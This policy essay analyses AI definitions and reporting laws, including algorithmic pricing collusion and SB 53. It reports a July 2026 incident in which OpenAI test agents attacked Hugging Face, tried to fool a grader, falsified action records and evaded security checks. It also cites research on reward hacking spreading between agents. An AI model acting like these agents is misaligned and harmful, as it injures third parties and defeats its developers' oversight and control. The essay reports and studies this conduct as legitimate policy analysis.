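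AB 325 makes lawsuits easier to start. In federal court, a plaintiff generally has to allege facts that exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. In California, a plaintiff now only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. Drivers who sued two petrol companies might therefore get to see the companies' records, but if each company had trained its own program, the records would contain no agreement. Firms with their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected", according to a legislative analysis quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

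New York made the larger change. Its law doesn't require proof that landlords reached an understanding with each other, because using the software in the prohibited way counts as the agreement. State of mind still matters, but only that of one landlord, and presumably only about what the software does. The law might cover a landlord's own program if it gathers competitors' advertised rents, since it doesn't explicitly require the other landlords to supply the data or use the software. But a court could read "collecting" data "from" landlords more narrowly, as requiring them to hand it over.

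### Would a rule based on effects work better?

These laws cover pricing programs, but their duties depend on a shared understanding of the kind that people reach. If the duties depended instead on a sustained rise in prices caused by the way firms' programs interact, the laws would cover the two petrol companies. This reliance on a human kind of agreement therefore causes the gap, although the same gap exists for human managers who coordinate without talking. The gap matters more for programs if they can easily coordinate this way, because managers seldom succeed at it.

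An effects rule would have to separate high prices caused by the programs from high prices with other causes. Calvano and colleagues knew the competitive price exactly because they had chosen the costs and the demand formula, but a regulator has to estimate it. Suppose the law penalised any petrol station whose margin was more than 20% above the estimated competitive level. A station could exceed that limit because a road closure had cut it off from its competitors, or because the estimate was wrong.

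Even a perfect estimate would not settle who is to blame. In the German markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise until all the stations had adopted the software. A station that bought it in 2017 might therefore break the rule in 2019 because a competitor bought it too, without having changed anything itself. It also isn't clear what the owner should then do, other than charge whatever price the regulator considers competitive.

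Regulators could examine the programs instead, which they can't do with a manager's mind. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its industry. Clark and Ershov would flag a program that punishes price cuts to keep prices high. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response after price rises, so regulators using this test could mistake a program's general tendency to return to old prices for a threat. They could also miss harmful programs, since *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how high prices can arise without threats.

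Testing one firm's program alone would miss much of the problem. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained together, with learning switched off, 80% of the price increase disappeared. A regulator would need to run the competing firms' actual programs together and measure the prices they produce.

Market effects are probably best used to start an investigation, not to prove guilt. If margins rose after every station in a town adopted pricing software, the authority could test the programs together and order changes, such as retraining them or limiting how quickly they respond to each other. Retraining might only help for a while, because rematched programs that keep learning can push prices up again. The authority could fine only firms that agreed to coordinate, or that kept using a program after being shown its effect on prices. An owner who didn't know about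 this effect would have to change the software but would not be punished.

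## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents and the incident-reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that were part of a test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, and one of its clauses covers actions that would amount to certain crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human". State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Most of the law's reporting duties begin only after deaths, injuries or enormous losses, so the human comparison had little to do with that result.

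### What the agents did

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

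Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks posted a request for help where other agents could read it. About 1,200 agents eventually used the same place as a message board.

Within hours they had found another way to work out the hidden data, but they believed a grader would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained that way. They then spent much of their effort trying to fool the grader. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold files showing how the scoring worked. On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an attack on the company, ran their own code on its servers and copied private records. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the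 rest on 13 July.

The agents had predicted that a grader might check how they obtained the data, but OpenAI's version of the test never did, so they could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found an agent that refused to take part, and between three and six that considered telling a person about the misbehaviour but did not.

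METR's team had too much text to read most of the transcripts, so it gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The team caught several errors in that analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it, which limits how far anyone can rely on these findings. The basic counts are more reliable than the descriptions of what agents were trying to do, because the team could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them.

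### Copies, sacrifices and speed

Some of the group's behaviour has no close counterpart among human hackers. Many agents had exact duplicates, copies of the same model with the same task. About ten hours after the message board began, a duplicate of its founder appeared with a much larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the duplicate then directed hundreds of agents. METR noticed that agents often understood very cryptic messages at once, perhaps because the writer and reader were copies of the same or similar models. Human criminals would have needed time to explain the plan and decide whom to trust.

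Agents also risked their own runs to help the group. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not normally observe the scoring. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped, although this could not help them and might make them fail. Others tried experiments that could permanently crash their own runs. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent with a very large budget hesitated before agreeing: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

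Many volunteers expected to fail anyway, because they had already seen the hidden data in a way they thought the grader would penalize. They also had little to lose beyond a test result. Criminal law relies on the fear of prison to deter a person from taking the same risk for a gang. That threat doesn't work on an agent that will stop running in an hour, so any deterrent has to target the company that runs it.

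The group was also fast. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Human hackers use automated tools too, but they can't move hundreds of skilled colleagues to a new project in a morning.

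### Coordinators, assignments and vetoes

In other ways the group resembled an ordinary organisation. The duplicate that had received the founder's notes sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents it instructed often delegated parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator. During the attack, other agents took over as coordinators and divided the work into "lanes".

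Agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. One agent would own a file or tool, and others could ask it to hold off or could veto a plan. One agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private data set. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The vetoing agent used the same name as the one that found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

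The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Others ignored holds. Some posted under the wrong name, and after one such mix-up several agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

Courts have long been able to treat people who divide up a crime as conspirators, and to hold a company responsible for what its staff do. A comparison with people therefore fits this half of the attack fairly well, as long as it is with a company and its employees, which are a much better model than a lone hacker.

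### How cheating spreads between agents

The agent that continued because its peers were "doing it" may be an example of a wider pattern. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out whether cheating spreads between agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault, or they could break their instructions by writing code designed only to pass that test.

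In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The comparison between neighbours doesn't by itself prove that one agent influenced another, but Vaid also directly controlled what agents saw. When a team's record included a single cheat, marked as accepted, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%. Among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, the same change raised it from 17% to 58%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that had seen them still cheated.

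Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. They may also learn from it a method that works. Both explanations could apply to the Hugging Face attack, where agents shared working techniques and encouraged each other. An OpenAI researcher suggested a third possibility to METR, that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations.

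The results may not hold for every model or task. All the agents in the networks ran on one OpenAI model, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment, and it reported the faulty test every time it had seen an accepted cheat. Still, the OpenAI model cheated only 7% of the time when it worked alone, so a developer that tests one agent at a time could conclude that such a model is nearly harmless and then deploy it in teams where most agents cheat.

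### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 does not mention groups of agents. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", as reproduced by CounselStack, starts with a developer's work on a frontier model, including its development and use. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that this work will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a "single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

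- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight
- without such oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evades the control of its developer or user

If at least the research model exceeded the law's compute threshold, the agents' conduct fits two items on the list, because they carried out a cyberattack that nobody supervised and evaded OpenAI's control. The statute puts cyberattacks in the same clause as the listed crimes, but the comparison to a human applies only to the crimes. Deciding that the attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack therefore doesn't require imagining that a person did it.

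However, the attack was far too small. Nobody was hurt, and the known financial damage was limited. The law counts intangible property, so stolen data could add to the total, but nothing published suggests a loss near $1 billion.

The "single incident" condition could matter in other attacks by groups of agents. Suppose copies of one model break into 600 companies over a month and cause $2 million of damage at each, for a total of $1.2 billion. A prosecutor would call this one campaign, while the developer could call it 600 incidents, and the statute doesn't define "single incident". But because the statute refers to what a frontier model does and never mentions individual agents, the state can add up the acts of a thousand copies without first deciding whether each copy is a separate wrongdoer.

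### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must plan for catastrophic risks. The duty to report depends on a second definition, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the values it learned in training), or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | Not met |
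| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not met |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

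Three of the four kinds require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI article. The fourth has three conditions, and in July Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack clearly met all of them. METR's August report supplies some of the evidence they lacked.

**Deception.** In July it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI. METR found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which all appeared to be small tests. The agents were mostly trying to fool a grader they imagined. A grader marks answers, so a developer could argue that it is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. But agents also frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's,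 and these checks are easier to describe as controls. So this condition looks easier to meet than it did in July.

To be reportable, the deception must take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skill within a closed environment, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack another company. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this condition too. KQED reads the exception more broadly and reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The narrower reading fits the text better, since "this behavior" refers to the deception. But the wording leaves room for doubt, and a company could use that doubt to avoid reporting an incident by describing its tests in very general terms.

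**Increased risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition. Better hacking skills increase the damage a model could do, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with limited losses is much less serious than 50 deaths. However, the attack showed that hundreds of agents could escape their developer's control and work together to hack a company. The law lists both kinds of conduct among its catastrophic risks, and the same behaviour in a hospital's network could kill people.

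A reasonable lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack had to be reported. A deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. Neither would therefore clearly have required more.

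Even a mandatory report would have revealed little, and less than OpenAI voluntarily announced on 21 July. Under the reporting section, as reproduced by CounselStack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. A developer normally has 15 days to file one, but must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

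### Which words caused the gap

One way to find the cause is to change one part of the law at a time and ask whether OpenAI would then have had to report.

Even if the legislature replaced the comparison to a human crime with a list of acts in neutral terms, such as "taking property without permission", the attack would still count as a cyberattack that did too little damage.

Without the words "causing death or bodily injury", the third kind of incident would have covered OpenAI's loss of control over its agents. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring reports of lost control and stolen models even when nobody suffers harm. They argue that a reporting law exists to produce information, so it makes little sense to require proof of great danger before anyone files a report.

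Changes to the fourth kind would have a less certain effect. If the legislature dropped the condition about increased catastrophic risk, the attack would probably qualify, though OpenAI could still dispute the deception. Removing only the exception for evaluations would settle the argument about testing but leave the other two conditions in place.

The harm thresholds therefore explain most of the gap, and the uncertain treatment of testing explains much of the rest. Both reflect a choice about how much to require of developers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. If thresholds are so low that an office receives a report of every blocked login, it will struggle to notice the important ones. But a report that consists of a date and a few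 paragraphs takes a large developer very little effort.

In August, OpenAI also asked California for a stronger law, one that would require developers to monitor new models for incidents such as break-ins during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter security standards throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. The article also quotes the head of an AI control company, who warned that the extra costs could form a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the rules might be necessary anyway.

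Monitoring addresses a weakness, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. But monitoring alone would not close the reporting gap, because a developer could see its agents break into another company and still have no duty to tell the state if the harm was small.

### Where the human comparison would matter

The comparison could decide the outcome in cases that don't involve a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. Suppose 20,000 companies each use a copy of the same frontier model to manage their cash. A false rumour spreads that a bank is in trouble. Within minutes, every copy moves its client's deposits elsewhere, and the bank collapses with losses of $3 billion.

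No copy broke into a computer, and each did what its client would have wanted. A person who withdrew the same money would have committed no crime. SB 53 would therefore not treat the collapse as a catastrophic risk, however large the loss. A rule against any unsupervised conduct that causes a loss this large would cover it.

People can start a bank run too, and human law doesn't treat them as criminals either. As with pricing programs, the comparison with people carries over a limit of human law that matters more for machines. Thousands of treasurers would hear the rumour at different times and judge it differently, while copies of one model may all reach the same conclusion at once. The neutral rule could also count an ordinary fall in share prices as an AI incident, but a legislature could limit it to losses that result from many copies of one model acting alike.

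Another difficulty is that some crimes require intent. Theft, for example, normally requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else. Suppose an agent at a shipping company misreads the ownership records and releases cargo worth $1.2 billion to the wrong firm, which sells it and disappears. A clerk who made the same mistake would not be guilty of theft, so this clause would not apply to the agent.

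Now suppose the agent noted that the records looked wrong and released the cargo anyway to meet a deadline. Under SB 53, the test is whether the "conduct" would be a crime if a human had committed it, but the law doesn't specify what that human knows or wants. A court might infer intent from the actions, as courts often do with people. It might also look at the agent's written reasoning, which in the Hugging Face attack often showed that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. As with the pricing agents, such notes are useful but imperfect evidence.

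Knowledge and action can also be split between copies of a model. For example, one copy detects that an invoice is false, and another collects the money without that information. If two employees did this without speaking to each other, it would be hard to convict either of fraud. SB 53 refers to the conduct of a "frontier model", so a court could combine one copy's knowledge with the other's action. But the court would then be treating the two copies as if they were one person.

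The comparison with a human has a clear advantage, though. If the clause only listed murder, assault, extortion and theft, a developer could argue that these crimes require a guilty mind, that software has none, and that no theft had therefore taken place. The comparison rules out this defence. It also lets legislators rely on centuries of criminal law instead of writing a new definition of theft for machines. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, similarly bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

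A human comparison can broaden a reporting law. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion. Chaudhry said that people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and that it would likely be a crime under federal computer law. If SB 53 had required a report of any AI action that would be a computer crime if a person did it, however little harm it caused, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to file one.

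### The EU's duty to report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 3(49) defines these incidents by their results, including death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not compare the AI's conduct with a human's, and it sets no monetary threshold like SB 53's $1 billion.

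Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents of this kind may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. It was less forthcoming about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required.

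Agents count as AI systems under the Act, so the dispute is about whether its duties apply to tests inside a company. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission told Soares that providers must nevertheless manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus on the question. He describes the Act as product legislation built around events such as placing something on the market, but a model that is never released can still break into a real company.

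The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside the laboratory. The phrase poorly describes an accidental escape, even one that reached Hugging Face's servers. The Commission has a stronger argument that the Act applies because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, at least if OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU in July. An attack carried out only by an unreleased model would be harder to bring within the Act.

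The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. In October, it sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Commission had found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

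*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month, though the decision could slip to January. The article relies on a Bloomberg report that cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission has confirmed only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

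The same unnamed people suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then examine what the companies did to anticipate and prevent an escape, and the exact amount of harm would matter less. The Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applies to research.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its conduct as the developer. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older bodies of law. The state's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that endangers or seriously interferes with the community, such as a factory that pollutes a river.

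Neither requires the state to show that an agent committed a crime or intended anything. The complaint calls the attack foreseeable and rejects "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, and used a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring. A court would similarly ask what an owner knew about an unreliable guard dog and a broken fence if the dog escaped through it.

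This approach suits groups of agents. The state can hold OpenAI responsible for the whole test without working out which of 700 agents took which step, or whether duplicates count as one offender. The approach also avoids SB 53's harm thresholds. Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the practices the state objects to.

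The state must still show that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading and that the danger extends to the public, although the attack's direct victim was one company. In its complaint, the state therefore cites other intrusions, including one into a foreign government's health database, and argues that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If other companies used similar precautions, OpenAI may argue that its own were reasonable, though precautions can be standard across an industry and still be unreasonable.

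A lawsuit also comes late and depends on information the defendant holds. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and is cooperating with the office. If SB 53 required developers to report every loss of control, even if no one was hurt, the state would already have a dated description of each one.

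## How the kinds of definition compare, and where each leaves agents

The 2018 US definition explicitly compares AI with people, yet it covers more kinds of software than four newer definitions that do not make that comparison. The table applies all five to examples from the earlier cases. The licence plate reader was trained on sample photographs, the genome-design model is Evo 2, and the pricing program uses Q-learning. The companion chatbot runs on LLaMa 3.1. The thousand coding agents are copies of a leading company's 2026 model, whose training compute is not public. For the chatbot and the agents, the last two columns refer to the underlying model.

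| Example | US, 2018 | US, 2020 | EU AI system | EU general-purpose model | SB 53 frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence plate reader | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Genome-design model | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |
| Companion chatbot | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Self-learning pricing program | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
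| Thousand coding agents | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Unclear |

The 2018 definition covers every example because they all learned from data, which satisfies its first limb. SB 53's definition doesn't clearly cover any of them. Unlike Congress in 2018, California attached duties to its term, so it had a reason to keep the definition narrow.

A definition that leaves out a system creates a gap only if no other law deals with the danger. The chatbot's model falls below SB 53's compute threshold, but California's companion chatbot law still applies to the chatbot. A law whose definition covers a system also may not deal with the danger. Three definitions cover the pricing program, but the AI Act does not list price-setting as a high-risk use, and the main obstacle to dealing with the danger is in competition law.

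Evo 2 has the largest number of unclear cells in the table. Under the 2020 definition, a DNA sequence that a scientist types in may not count as an "environment" that the model perceives. In the EU, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A laboratory that downloads Evo 2's weights therefore has a model, while Nvidia's drug-discovery platform probably offers a system. Whether Evo 2 is a general-purpose model depends on how finely one divides reading and writing DNA into separate tasks.

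It is unclear whether the 2020 definition covers the coding agents, because they may set objectives that no person chose. It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers them, because many leading models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law's threshold. Each agent is an AI system under the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not settle whether a thousand agents working together count as one system or a thousand.

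### Strengths and weaknesses of each kind

A technique-based definition is easy to apply and can identify an unfamiliar kind of model before anyone has shown what the model can do. None of the definitions in the table identifies DNA models as clearly as the revoked US order did.

Such definitions list techniques, and those lists go out of date. Nicholas Garcia, in the closing essay of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, gives two older examples in which legislators described the technology of their time. Early US telecommunications law assumed telephone calls, each of which held a circuit open from end to end. Data networks break messages into packets, so they were hard to classify. Early internet copyright law assumed that a central company could take material down, which suited large platforms better than file-sharing between individuals.

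A capability-based definition classifies a system by the dangerous things it can do, but this works only if someone tests for them. A developer that tests its model only for hacking and weapons skills may never learn that the model is unusually good at persuading bank staff to transfer money.

The testers also need enough staff and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed requirement to assess frontier models before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body.

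A function-based definition lasts longest and covers unfamiliar mechanisms without naming them, but it is broad, so legal duties depend more on later clauses. Garcia observes that companion terms such as "high-risk system" and "consequential decision" often determine who has duties and when. In the EU, for example, an ordinary licence plate reader is an AI system but probably falls outside the high-risk requirements, because a number plate is not a biometric feature and the AI Act's list of police uses concerns matters such as profiling people and judging evidence. Krafft and colleagues feared that policymakers would overlook plate readers because they don't resemble people, but here plate readers are probably left out because of the list of uses.

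Vague wording has also become riskier in the United States. In 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term or change a number, so Cavello and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that it can no longer leave definitions to agencies. But if Congress says nothing, a judge will decide questions such as whether a file of DNA counts as an "environment".

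A law can use all three kinds of definition for different purposes. Function is a good basis for its scope, because lawmakers then don't have to predict the next technique. To choose which models to test for capabilities, the law can filter them by training compute, as Heim and Koessler propose, and also by type of training data. The AI Act comes fairly close to this for general-purpose models, although its filter misses models like Evo 2.

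### Gaps around agents

Agents are a problem for every kind of definition, partly because laws and tests apply to different units. SB 53 regulates models, most of the AI Act regulates systems, and testers usually measure single runs, but the danger may come from a group of agents.

Suppose a test finds that a coding agent deletes a live database in one run out of a thousand. A company might accept that risk for one agent. If it uses a thousand agents and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one deletes a database is:

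1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Copies of one model probably won't make independent mistakes, because one oddly worded instruction may mislead all of them. The company may then have more days without an accident, but also an occasional day when hundreds of agents fail together. Testing single runs would reveal neither the 63% nor the clustering.

A law that regulates models at least allows the actions of a model's copies to be counted together. This is harder when a group's agents run on different models. If 600 of the agents run on one company's model and 400 on another's, each developer may blame the other for the damage. SB 53 requires only that a developer's work "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, so both could be responsible. But neither developer could have found the problem by testing its own model alone.

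Another gap concerns who set the agent's objective. It arises only when a definition mentions objectives, so drafters can easily avoid it. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the office of Senator Mark Warner, describes an agent as acting "in service of a defined goal" without requiring that a person set the goal. But the description also requires "minimal human oversight", so an agent that asks permission before every step might not qualify, even if its user approves each request without reading it.

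Agents also change after assessment, often because a customer gives them a password or connects a new tool without telling the developer. Stricter duties for developers would not solve this unless customers also had to report or control such changes.

Rules that apply only once a product goes on sale don't cover an agent that escapes during testing. Rules for internal testing would have to distinguish a harmless failure inside a closed environment from a failure that reaches another company's servers.

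### Three federal bills

In late 2026, members of Congress proposed three bills on frontier AI. The oldest grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's main provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model much as SB 53 does, with the same compute threshold. The bill keeps one of SB 53's human comparisons, the clause on conduct that would be a crime if a person committed it. It drops another, covering "assistance that is not publicly available" where SB 53 covers "expert-level" help with certain weapons.

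Removing that comparison could narrow the law. Suppose a model uses only published facts to guide a novice through making a weapon, correcting each mistake along the way. An expert could give the same help, so "expert-level" describes it well. Under the bill, the developer could argue that all the information was already public. The prosecution would then have to argue that patient, personal guidance is itself assistance the public can't otherwise get.

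The bill also takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the 2020 act, so it leaves the same uncertainty about models that abandon their task. SB 53 avoids this uncertainty by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives".

The compute threshold is a more practical problem. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, confirms that the bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it. The official must take account of advances in training methods, which would normally be a reason to lower the figure. Many of the bill's duties also apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million. A company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model could therefore avoid those duties both because its model used too little compute and because the company had spent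 too little.

The bill does better on harm during testing. It lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, without requiring injury or death. Its exception for evaluations covers only models that deceive their developers, so loss of control during testing still counts. If OpenAI's research model exceeded the compute threshold, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been a critical safety incident. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could dispute whether an escape it quickly stopped would qualify.

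The July bill was weaker on groups of agents than the June draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft did not require a catastrophe to arise from a "single incident". The July bill restored those words, so a developer could again argue that 600 break-ins over a month are 600 separate events.

The bill also covers a "substantial modification" to a model, which includes adding a feature, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning or releasing the model's weights, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This covers a developer that gives its model a new tool. It probably doesn't cover a retailer that connects an existing agent to another database, or an agent that finds the database itself.

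Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. The added category is a clear example of a law directed at a non-humanlike risk, since no person can build a faster copy of their own mind and have that copy build the next one.

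The other two bills also describe the AI they cover by how advanced it is, not by how much it resembles people. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December to oversee "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, describes the SAFE AI Act as setting safety requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence".

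According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would not by itself stop an unreleased model from attacking a company during a test. A model could also receive a licence without the approval settling what happens when customers later combine hundreds of copies.

The SAFE AI Act addresses more of the gaps. Government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim like Hugging Face might then recover its losses without proving a crime or working out which of 700 agents did what. The word "unintended" could still cause disputes. If a user tells an agent to get a competitor's prices "by any means", the developer may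 argue that the agent did what its user intended.

The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Like Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research, a limit on speed doesn't depend on whether any system matches a human researcher.

The three bills also differ on who should do the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, whereas SAFE assigns it to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. SAFE's approach is more convincing for unreleased agents, because evaluators already inside the company could see a test go wrong. Its main weakness is timing, as Hashim and colleagues report that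 most of its measures, apart from emergency powers to halt dangerous models, would take effect only after 18 months.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore took a different approach in January 2026, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use agents. The framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

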